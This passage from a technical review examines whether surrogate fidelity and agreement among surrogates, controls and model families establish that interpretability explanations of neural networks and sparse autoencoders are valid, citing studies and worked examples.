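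The same can be true of the strength of an interaction. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) switch parts of a language model's input on and off and write the model's output as a weighted sum of products of these switches. The products are uncorrelated, so the squared errors in all the weights add up to d², and a close match guarantees accurate weights. In the earlier network 3x₁ + x₁x₂, the weight of x₁x₂ is 1, but the best linear surrogate gives it a weight of 0. The distance d is also 1, so this error is the largest the bound allows, even though the surrogate explains 90% of the variance.

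*Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (Panin, 2019) proves a similar bound for Sobol indices, which divide the variance of a function's output among its inputs and their combinations. An input's total effect is the share of the variance that involves it, alone or jointly with other inputs. Let e be d divided by the standard deviation of the network's output. If the inputs are independent, the surrogate's total effects are within e of the network's. If the surrogate ignores an input, the network's total effect for that input is at most e², the share of variance that the surrogate leaves unexplained. For example, the linear surrogate 3x₁ ignores x₂ and leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, and the total effect of x₂ in the network is exactly 10%.

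These guarantees require very high scores. To keep every index within 0.1, a surrogate must explain 99% of the variance. At 90%, the bound is 0.32. The guarantees also concern averages, so a surrogate that is wrong by 1 for one applicant in 10,000 and exact for everyone else has a d of only 0.01.

### Properties that no score protects

A very small change to a function can completely change some of its properties. The network 3x₁ + 0.001x₁x₂ contains an interaction that the surrogate 3x₁ lacks, yet the surrogate explains more than 99.9999% of the variance.

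It is even less safe to assume that the network has as many thresholds as the tree. For the earlier network with a diagonal boundary, going from 20 leaves to 50 raises a tree's fidelity from 97.5% to 99%, but also raises the number of thresholds on single inputs from 19 to 49. The network has no such thresholds, so the 50-leaf tree is less accurate on this point despite its higher fidelity.

Rankings can also change without much effect on fidelity. Burger fitted LIME surrogates to 250 predictions of a random forest trained on census data, then refitted them after independently shuffling the inputs of the sampled records. The top-ranked input changed in 20.4% of cases, compared with 8.0% when Burger only drew a new sample. The mean squared disagreement with the forest rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066, so the score gave no reason to prefer either ranking.

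*How do I fool you?* (2019) proves that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead people about whether to trust a model. This can happen when other inputs reveal a prohibited one. For example, if every applicant's postcode determined their ethnicity, a surrogate that used only postcodes could give the same output on every real application as a network that used ethnicity. The order of steps inside a network is even harder to establish from fidelity scores, because two networks can give the same output for every possible input but compute it differently.

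Analysts can often avoid the problem by asking how strong an interaction is rather than whether there is any, since fidelity can bound only the answer to the first question. They have no similar substitute for questions about the order of steps.

### What the score compares, and where

A fidelity score also depends on which outputs the analyst compares. In the running example, 3x₁ matches every approve-or-refuse decision, so an analyst who compared only decisions would see no family misfit.

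*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap when using language models as stand-ins for one another. These stand-ins are surrogates only in a looser sense, because they are not simplified models. Across eleven models that answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, median agreement was 0.718 on how strongly to favour "yes" but only 0.451 on how much each sentence mattered, where 1 is perfect agreement. The gap narrowed when the researchers compared only questions with the same correct answer, and it reversed when both models answered correctly. Part of the agreement on outputs therefore reflected only that both models knew the answer.

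The choice of inputs can matter just as much. Burger trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, chose 50 points near its decision boundary, and fitted a logistic surrogate around each one. Burger trained the surrogates on 3,000 random points each and scored them on 4,500 new ones. The "skill" column gives the reduction in squared disagreement with the network, compared with always predicting the network's average output. A skill of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no improvement.

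| Distance from the explained point | Share of scored points | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All points | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The surrogates matched the network least well near the points they were meant to explain. The overall fidelity score doesn't show this because it is a weighted average, and few of the scored points lay nearby. At the explained points, surrogate and network differed by about 0.19 in probability. Fitting the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions made almost no difference.

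*Faithful to What?* reports a similar drop for a network that predicts house prices in California. The training data came from the middle 80% of the income range, where a linear surrogate explained about 65% of the variance in the network's outputs. The surrogate explained only 29% for the bottom tenth but again about 65% for the top tenth, so unfamiliar inputs do not always lower the score.

Panin's bound can allow for a change in the distribution of inputs, but it becomes looser. Suppose x₁ is +1 in 90% of the cases an analyst scores but in only half of the cases that matter. The limit on d then grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. If the scored cases leave out some type of input, the bound does not limit the error on that type.

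### Simplified models on new inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this problem in small language models. They trained the models on sequences of nested brackets, in which the model must predict the right type of closing bracket. They then simplified the part of an attention layer that determines which earlier bracket the model attends to. One method kept only the directions in which the layer's activations varied most across 1,000 training sequences.

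With four directions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. A second method, which replaced each activation with the centre of the nearest cluster, produced the same kind of gap. Both simplifications would have misled an analyst who compared them into thinking that the original handles new patterns badly.

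A third method made the layer attend only to the highest-scoring bracket. The resulting model matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, so an analyst relying on it would have overestimated the original.

Friedman and colleagues also found gaps in larger models of computer code. When they simplified one attention head that helps copy earlier words, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java, the training language, and as low as 61% for other programming languages. On average, there was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java code. They suggest that a simplification keeps the features that vary most in the data used to build it, and can lose weaker features that matter only in unfamiliar cases. Using more varied data to build the simplification might help, but it could still lose a weak feature.

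### Testing the network itself

An analyst who can query the network doesn't have to infer a property from a surrogate. For an interaction between two inputs, four queries are enough to calculate the second difference:

f(1, 1) − f(1, −1) − f(−1, 1) + f(−1, −1)

For a network f, the quantity f(1, 1) − f(1, −1) − f(−1, 1) + f(−1, −1) is the effect of x₂ when x₁ = 1 minus its effect when x₁ = −1. It is 0 for any additive function u(x₁) + v(x₂). For 3x₁ + x₁x₂, it is 4 − 2 − (−4) + (−2) = 4. These four queries therefore reveal an interaction that linear surrogates cannot, however many are fitted.

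A non-zero second difference proves that the two inputs interact, but a zero rules out an interaction only at those four points. The result also depends on the scale of the output. If a network's log-odds for four applicants are 0, 2, 2 and 4, their second difference is 0, but the second difference of the corresponding probabilities (0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98) is −0.28. The analyst therefore has to choose the scale before testing whether two inputs interact.

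*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) uses the same formula for inputs that are either present or absent. With more than two inputs, the result for a pair can depend on the values of the others. If there are 40 inputs, the other 38 have 2³⁸ possible settings, or about 275 billion. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) try only two settings, the actual case and a neutral baseline, and average the squared results so that opposite signs cannot cancel. If every input is 1 in the actual case and 0 in the baseline, this method misses the interaction between x₁ and x₂ in x₁x₂x₃(1 − x₄), which appears only when x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0. Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixed cases are unlikely to matter.

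To test a reported threshold, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, set the input to a value just below it in every record, average the model's outputs, and repeat with a value just above it. The two values are 4% of the input's range apart, and a step counts if the average log-odds change by at least 0.25 in the reported direction.

Trees fitted to the diagonal network placed a cut on x₁ at 0.5. If the analyst scans x₁ from 0.48 to 0.52, the share of approvals rises only from 48% to 52%, whereas a real cut on x₁ alone would raise it from 0% to 100%. Scanning x₁ for individual applicants also shows that there is no fixed cut, because the decision switches to approval at x₁ = 0.7 for an applicant with x₂ = 0.3 and at x₁ = 0.4 for one with x₂ = 0.6. When a network's output is continuous, the analyst also has to decide how steep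 a rise counts as a step.

Reliance on an input can be measured by its total effect. The analyst takes random cases x, redraws only the input in question to get x′, and calculates

T = average of (f(x) − f(x′))² / (2 × variance of f)

In the running example, redrawing x₂ changes its value half the time, and each change moves the output by 2. The average squared change is 2, so T = 2/(2 × 10) = 0.1.

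For a single case, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, analyse a simple test that tries random nearby values and reports reliance if any of them changes the output by more than a chosen amount. It never raises a false alarm. If there is a known limit L on how steeply the output can change, n queries detect reliance on one input with a probability of at least

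1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the change in output that counts and δ is how far the input may move. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a probability of 92%.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for model classes as flexible as most neural networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot be guaranteed to do better than random guessing on this question. In their experiments on eight datasets, both methods were almost always close to guessing. Plain gradients and LIME did much better, but only sometimes.

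Queries cannot reveal an intermediate step, so the analyst has to change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as the proposed circuit implies. Setting e to 0 in the XOR network was one such test.

### Where direct tests fall short

Changing inputs one at a time can create cases that never occur. Burger added random noise to five facts about people in census data, and about 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because they contained negative capital gains or losses. Preserving the correlations between inputs did not help. Resampling similar real records avoided the problem entirely, but real records may not contain the combination that a test requires. For instance, the four queries that test for an interaction between income and savings include the unrealistic applicant with huge savings and no income.

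The number of possible tests also grows quickly with the number of inputs. If Bilodeau and colleagues' test must cover ten inputs that change together, it needs about 20,000 queries instead of five. A network with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs to check for interactions and about 75 million groups of five. *SPEX* (2025) avoids an exhaustive search by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It needs about 20,000 queries for 100 inputs and groups of up to five.

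Butler and colleagues match the faithfulness of *SPEX* with about a tenth as many queries. They fit boosted trees, which add up many small trees, to the language model's outputs and read the interactions from the trees. This works because interactions in language models tend to be hierarchical. In two tasks, when a group of inputs had an important joint effect, more than 80% of the groups made by dropping one input did too. But this method has its own inductive bias, because greedy trees miss an interaction such as x₁x₂ and a search that relies on them could miss it too.

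Interventions inside a network can produce both false positives and false negatives. As an example of a false negative, suppose two units, e and e′, both detect that a and b differ, and the next layer uses the larger of their outputs. Setting e to 0 then changes nothing, because e′ still supplies the same signal. Setting both to 0 would reveal the redundancy, but a network with 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs to test.

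An intervention may also have an effect that misrepresents how the network normally works. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that this can happen when researchers intervene on a combination of units, and called the result an "interpretability illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition would also count some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. Interventions therefore need their own checks, such as whether they push the network into states it never normally reaches.

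Finally, some properties are defined only within a particular family of models. No experiment can show which input a neural network splits on first, because only trees have a first split. The analyst can instead measure which input has the largest total effect, but that input may not be the one the best tree splits on first.

### Why surrogates are still useful

Analysts can't test everything, but they can use surrogates to help choose what to test. A tree with eight leaves gives them at most seven cuts to scan, and an additive surrogate shows which curves have a surprising slope.

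Liu and Yang's study shows why the suggestions need checking. They had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, audit 32 models that predict outcomes after a stroke, using only queries. They had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as an artificial step in the effect of age. The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The surrogates it wrote explained 97.6% of the variance on average, although they typically had 128 terms.

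The auditor also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 reports on the models, and 60% of them failed. Most of the failures described something real but too small to count, and a lower cut-off would reduce their number. But 15% of the checkable reports described something the check could not find in the model. An auditor can therefore write a highly faithful surrogate and still report problems that aren't there.

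When analysts know exactly what to look for, they may not need a surrogate. Liu and Yang planted 24 flaws of three types, and their script found them all through queries, but it searched only for those types.

Surrogates from a single family can all miss the same effects. An analyst who tests only the effects that linear surrogates include will never test for an interaction. The surrogate's errors are a better guide to what to test. In the running example, subtracting the surrogate's prediction, 3x₁, from the network's output leaves +1 when x₁ and x₂ match and −1 when they differ. That pattern suggests an interaction, and the second difference confirms it.

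## Can a control network show that the agreement is spurious?

Direct tests are often impractical when a network has many inputs or when the property concerns its internal features. An analyst can instead test the method by fitting the same surrogate family in the same way to a control network already known to have or lack the property. If the surrogates reach the same consensus about a control that lacks the property, their consensus about the target is weak evidence at best. Controls help estimate how often the consensus appears when the property is absent, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

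The usual control has the target's architecture but random weights, so it lacks everything that training produces. A planted control is a network built to have the opposite of what the surrogates agree on. Random controls are easier to make, but they can miss a spurious consensus that a planted control would expose.

### Why random weights are not enough

Good linear surrogates of 3x₁ + x₁x₂ agree in making x₂ look almost irrelevant, because the best fit gives it a weight of 0. Suppose an analyst also fits linear surrogates to 20 networks with random weights. Nothing in a random network singles out x₂, so the surrogate's weight on x₂ will almost never be exactly 0. The target differs from all 20 controls, and the analyst may conclude that the surrogates show something about the target. They do show that the average effect of x₂ is zero, but the comparison with random networks doesn't reveal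 that x₂ still changes the output.

A control network with a planted interaction can show that the agreement is spurious. Linear surrogates give x₂ no weight for either 3x₁, which ignores x₂, or 3x₁ + x₁x₂, which uses it. In practice the analyst doesn't know the target's formula, but can still plant an interaction by adding x₁x₂ to the target's recorded outputs, and make a second control by subtracting it. The interaction terms of these two controls differ by 2x₁x₂, so at least one control has an interaction between x₁ and x₂. The best linear fit is the same for both controls as for the target, so at least one network that uses x₂ produces the same consensus. Adding x₂ itself to the outputs would raise its weight from 0 to 1, so the surrogates can detect an average effect.

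Lange and colleagues also used a planted control when they tested transcoders on a hand-built XOR network. But a network with four inputs may be too unlike a language model to show how often transcoders skip a step in one. Adding a property to the target's own outputs mostly avoids this problem, because the rest of the target stays the same.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation of a system that contains no relevant mechanism.

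The paper defines an explanation task by which questions about the network the surrogate must answer, which surrogates are admissible, and how errors are measured. The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of admissible surrogates. For a network that computes 3x₁ + x₁x₂, the best linear surrogate explains 90% of the variance in the output. But if the question is how the output changes when x₂ goes from −1 to +1, the right answer is 2x₁, which is +2 in half of the cases and −2 in the other half. Any linear surrogate predicts the same change in every case, so it explains none of the variance in the right answers.

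Besides misspecification and non-identifiability, the paper lists two other types of failure. One is estimation error, such as variation between random seeds or a missing correction for multiple comparisons. The other is a mismatch between what the researchers measured and what they claim. Comparing many surrogates helps with estimation error and non-identifiability. The surrogates still agree that x₂ is irrelevant because their agreement comes from misspecification and a mismatch. They measure the average effect of x₂, but the claim is that x₂ has no effect at all.

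A worked example in the paper shows how a preference for small circuits can also create a spurious consensus. Two units, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers look for the smallest set of units that reproduces the output when all the others are set to 0. Either A or B alone is enough. The two smallest circuits therefore agree in using a single unit, although the network uses two. More tests rule out both circuits. If the researchers set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit that contains only A.

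For random controls, the paper proposes a formal test. Researchers apply their method to the target and record a score, such as a classifier's accuracy. They then repeat the analysis on B control networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the target) / (B + 1)

With B controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 controls and 0.0099 for 100. The test keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any B, but only for the hypothesis that the target behaves like the controls. In the running example, if the score is how close the weight of x₂ is to 0, the target scores better than all 20 random networks and p is 0.048. The irrelevance of x₂ would therefore be a significant finding at the usual 5% threshold.

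Many controls are cheap because they require no retraining, and several cost no more than running the network once. The paper's suggestions include the following:

| Control | What it can help to answer |
|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | Does the result require any training? |
| Randomise one block of layers | Does it depend on what that block learned? |
| Rotate the activations at random | Does it depend on individual neurons? |
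| Shuffle the labels | Could the method fit arbitrary labels equally well? |
| Use a partly trained network | When in training does the result appear? |

The surrogate family determines which of these controls are useful. For example, a linear classifier without a penalty can undo any rotation, so it would give the same result on the rotated activations even if the original neurons were meaningful. All five controls remove or scramble structure, so they can't replace a planted control.

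The paper tried the test on probes, which are simple models that predict a label from a network's activations. It compared each trained model with 100 randomised versions:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Layers that beat the randomised versions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences | BERT | None |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences | BERT | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | Final layers |

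On the sentiment task, probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, beat random guessing by a wide margin. A researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have seen them all agree and might have concluded that BERT computes sentiment at every layer. Relative to the randomised models, the probes did increasingly well in later layers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

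In the test on places, the controls kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and a probe after all the randomised layers still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did better by about 25 standard deviations, so the later layers had learned something about geography. But much of the information was already in the embeddings.

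These results do not show that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech. Many words have a usual part of speech, so a token's embedding already carries much of this information, and random layers pass it on. The paper therefore recommends looking at how much the trained model adds.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Researchers often judge SAEs by whether a language model can describe when their latents fire. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this measure on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on each model and on four altered versions:

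| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Re-randomised | Replaced all weights with random ones that had the same mean and variance in each weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | The same, but kept the input and output embeddings |
| Step 0 | Used the model's actual weights from before training |
| Noise inputs | Kept the trained weights, but replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time it appeared |

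A language model wrote a description of each latent from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts also activated it. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the score for noise inputs was near chance. For the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed with size. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed activations were also broadly similar for the trained and randomised versions.

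The entropy of the tokens that activate a latent did distinguish the trained models from the randomised ones. This entropy is low if the latent fires on only one or a few different tokens. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise, which suggests that their latents mostly detected particular tokens. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, but it fits their expectation that only trained models would develop more abstract features. Another common measure is how much a model's predictions worsen when SAE reconstructions replace its activations, but it isn't useful for this comparison because a randomised model predicts badly anyway.

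If many SAEs all have latents that are easy to describe, this is therefore weak evidence that the language model learned those concepts. But the latents of a randomised model are not necessarily artifacts. Suppose the text contains a long list z of features, few of them active at once, and the embeddings represent them as x = Dz. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The list z is as sparse as before, and only the directions have changed. An SAE trained on Wx could therefore find real features of the text. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small artificial examples that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect explains the Pythia results.

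A model with random weights is a suitable control for the claim that training taught a model a feature, but not for the claim that the model's activations consist of a few features at a time, because the randomised model's activations may have that property too. The noise inputs are a better control for the second claim, since they break the link between tokens and activations. Their near-chance scores show that SAEs and automatic descriptions do not make everything look interpretable.

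### Random parts inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with a planted control. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at once, so the data had exactly the form that SAEs assume.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real language models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, so an analyst who compared the four types could wrongly conclude that the rarer features did not exist. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but the other three recovered almost none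 while still explaining about 67% of the variance. The SAEs had the right form in both cases, so the failures came from training.

The researchers then turned to real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. This time they randomised the SAE's decoder or encoder and left the language model alone. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma, with about 160 active latents:

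| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept close to its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how accurately the best single latent identifies a concept such as a text's sentiment, and a score of 0.5 is chance. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. The SAE whose decoder stayed close to its random start also scored 0.88 for interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

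That SAE came closest to matching the trained one overall, but it was less random than it sounds. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. It could still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The SAE could therefore learn a great deal within the limit. The SAE with a fully fixed decoder is a cleaner control, and it did much worse on editing and variance explained, though not on probing.

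Across all models and layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training therefore usually helped, but by less than one would expect if high scores required learned features. Korznikov and colleagues recommend reporting these baselines for every new type of SAE. They present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a judgment on SAEs.

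### When the measure is at fault

A random control can match the target because the measure is too blunt to show a real difference. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined this possibility for SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, which Korznikov and colleagues also used. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features and built a perfect SAE from those features. A test of whether SAEs can remove a misleading correlation ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma, scores on this test and one other fell during training at some settings.

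Korznikov and colleagues relied on neither of those tests. They did use probing, which generally gave higher scores to SAEs that matched the true features better but did not distinguish well among good SAEs. With 16 latents per probe, nearly all the trained SAEs scored above 0.99 on single features, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Single-latent probing is also noisy. When Chanin repeated the test on one SAE for the same layer of Gemma, differences of less than about 0.035 between single runs were unreliable. In the table above, the fully trained SAE and the one with a random decoder differ by 0.029, and Korznikov and colleagues found no significant difference between them even with three runs each. The features of these two SAEs may therefore differ more in quality than the probing scores suggest.

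### Agreement that passes a random control

Agreement between SAEs separates trained models from random ones better than interpretability does. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if that SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to the feature was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

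When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply across a wide range of similarity thresholds, even though automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly. The agreement on individual features therefore depends on something GPT-2 learned, not only on the SAE's design and the text. In the trained GPT-2, removing stable features from the reconstructed activations also harmed predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which roughly compensates for how rarely unstable features fire.

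Random controls can also work well for methods that do not use SAEs. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in the dimensions of a model's activations. In three models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, its scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 after training and from 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights (0.5 is chance). The paper attributes the above-chance scores with random weights to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers.

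However, passing a random control does not show that the family's form is right. All 96 of Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs share one form, and they could agree on features that distort what GPT-2 learned. For example, absorption could give a general feature the same false exception across runs. A GPT-2 with random weights would not reveal the error, because it never learned the general feature.

Researchers could look for such errors by planting features in GPT-2's activations. For example, they could add a small circle of seven points to the recorded activations for the days of the week, retrain the SAEs, and check whether the SAEs still assign each day a separate latent. They could then repeat the test with seven unrelated directions. If the SAEs produced the same seven latents both times, their agreement would not show whether GPT-2 represents the days as separate concepts or as points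 on a circle.

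## What does agreement across different families add?

When surrogates from a second family reach the same conclusion as the first, the first family's form is less likely to have produced the agreement, but only if the second family could have reached a different conclusion. If it could not, its agreement adds no evidence, because any mistake in the first family's conclusion would be repeated in the second's.

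### Comparing models that have different parts

Linear models have coefficients and trees have splits, so an analyst can't compare them part by part. But every model has outputs, which makes the following procedure possible:

1. Fit surrogates from each family to the same network on the same inputs.
2. Keep the families that match the network closely enough.
3. From each surrogate's outputs, calculate a quantity that every model has, such as how much the output changes when one input changes.
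4. Compare this quantity across the families.

For the running example, 3x₁ + x₁x₂, the results are:

| Model | Best fit | Variance explained | Average change when x₂ rises from −1 to +1 | Average size of that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 3x₁ | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Additive model | 3x₁ | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Tree with one split | 3x₁ | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Tree with two levels of splits | 3x₁ + x₁x₂ | 100% | 0 | 2 |
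| Network | – | – | 0 | 2 |

Whether step 3 reveals a difference depends on the quantity compared. All four families correctly give an average change of zero, so comparing only that would not show that they differ. The average size of the change separates the two-level tree from the other three. SHAP values would also separate them here, but they can hide such differences in other cases, as they did for x₁ + 2x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₂ + x₃.

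Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, recommend a similar procedure for slow simulators. One run of their aircraft simulator takes two to five minutes, and SHAP needs thousands of runs per case, so they can't calculate the simulator's own SHAP values. Instead, they compare the surrogates in pairs, ranking the inputs by the size of their SHAP values and scoring how well the two rankings match. The score multiplies the size of the value in position j by 1/log₂(j + 1), which gives the top positions the most weight.

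Such scores can overstate agreement. Suppose one surrogate gives two inputs SHAP values of 3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 3. The usual version of the score divides the second-ranked value by 1.58, so the first surrogate's own order is worth 3 + 1/1.58 = 3.63 and the reverse order is worth 1 + 3/1.58 = 2.89. The two surrogates therefore score 2.89/3.63, or 0.80 out of 1, although they rank the inputs in opposite orders. The score also ignores signs, so surrogates that disagree about whether an input raises or lowers the output can still score 1. An analyst should find out what unrelated rankings would score before treating 0.80 as agreement.

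Saves and colleagues want this check to ensure that the chosen surrogate reflects the simulator's real behaviour. The check can't ensure this if all the surrogates share a bias. An analyst who studies a neural network can often avoid the problem by calculating the same quantity for the network itself, because queries usually take little compute.

### When one family fits much worse

Step 2 requires a standard of fidelity, and the analyst can apply it to all families together or to each one separately. *CASHomon Sets* applies it to all of them together. It pools the families F₁ to F_M and keeps every model whose error is close to that of the best model in the whole pool:

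{ g ∈ F₁ ∪ … ∪ F_M : error of g ≤ error of the best model in any family + ε }

The paper sets ε at 5% of the best model's error and tries this on nine prediction tasks. Its models predict outcomes in data instead of imitating a network, but an analyst could build the same kind of set from surrogates. An algorithm that searches the pool efficiently found these numbers of good models:

| Task | Linear (elastic net) | Support vector machines | Single trees | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
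|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 234 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 130 |
| Bike rentals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 346 | 0 |
| Car evaluation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| COMPAS | 40 | 0 | 2 | 297 | 9 |
| COMPAS, yes-or-no inputs | 22 | 20 | 52 | 178 | 66 |
| FICO credit | 33 | 6 | 10 | 288 | 2 |
| German credit | 61 | 135 | 0 | 154 | 7 |
| Monk 2 (a logic puzzle) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Artificial data | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 328 |

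The search started with several families, but only one survived in three of the nine tasks, so any consensus in those sets is still within one family. The counts also depend on which settings the search tried, so 297 boosted trees and 9 neural networks should not be weighed as 297 votes to 9.

A tolerance set as a percentage of the best error is especially risky when the target is a network. On the Monk 2 task, a neural network made no errors, so a 5% tolerance left no room for any imperfect model. A network's outputs contain no noise, so a large enough surrogate may also come close to zero error when the target is a network, and the rule would then exclude every surrogate that people can read. An absolute limit on the error avoids this.

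Judging each family only against its own best member has the opposite problem. For Monk 2, the paper also reports a Rashomon set of only small decision trees. Some of these trees predicted worse than a constant, and in some, an input had negative importance, meaning that shuffling its values improved the predictions. They all qualified because the best small tree was also poor.

On the artificial data, a strict common standard excluded every linear model and every boosted tree. The outcome was x₄ + x₅ + x₄x₅ plus a little noise. Linear models can't represent the product, which accounts for about a third of the variance. Excluding them was useful, since they would all have agreed that there was no interaction. But boosted trees can represent interactions and might have provided a useful check.

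When a family fits poorly, the analyst can make it more flexible, for instance by allowing more leaves. If it still fits poorly, the remaining gap is evidence about the network. In the running example, additive models explain 90% of the variance, and adding one term for the pair x₁ and x₂ raises this to 100%. This comparison reveals the interaction and its size, which a vote among the families would not. A family that fits poorly can still be useful for questions that its misfit doesn't affect, such as the average effect of x₂.

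### How much explanations differ between families

*CASHomon Sets* also compares which inputs the good models rely on. It measures an input's importance by shuffling that input's values, as Fisher and colleagues did, and rescales the results so that each model's most important input scores 1. In the COMPAS task with yes-or-no inputs, one input records whether a defendant has any prior offences. Its importance was close to 0 or close to 1 in most of the small trees in the single-family Rashomon set, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in most models in the pooled set.

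The small trees' all-or-nothing answers probably come partly from their size. The task has other inputs about prior offences, so a tree with few splits can use one of them in place of another, while a larger model can use several. An analyst who had only the trees might conclude that this input's importance was almost completely uncertain, but results from the other families suggest that it is moderate.

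*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* measures such differences on a larger scale. On each of 24 datasets, it trained four kinds of tree model (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forests) and logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. For the test cases on which all five models made the same prediction, about 68% of the total, it calculated the rank correlation between each pair of models' SHAP values. A correlation of 1 means that both models rank the inputs in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

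Over 93,510 comparisons, the average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. Five other linear models gave similar results. The three boosted-tree programs had correlations of 0.71 to 0.73 with each other, but only about 0.6 with random forests. An analyst who compared only boosted trees would have overestimated how well the explanation holds across models.

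In census data on income, the paper examined 200 people for whom XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction. The two models' top three inputs differed for 199 of them. XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied mainly on education, sex and age. Someone checking for sex discrimination might flag only the logistic regression, even though XGBoost's "relationship" input can also reveal sex through the categories "husband" and "wife".

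A second experiment added neural networks:

| | Linear | Tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Tree | | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | | | 0.55 |

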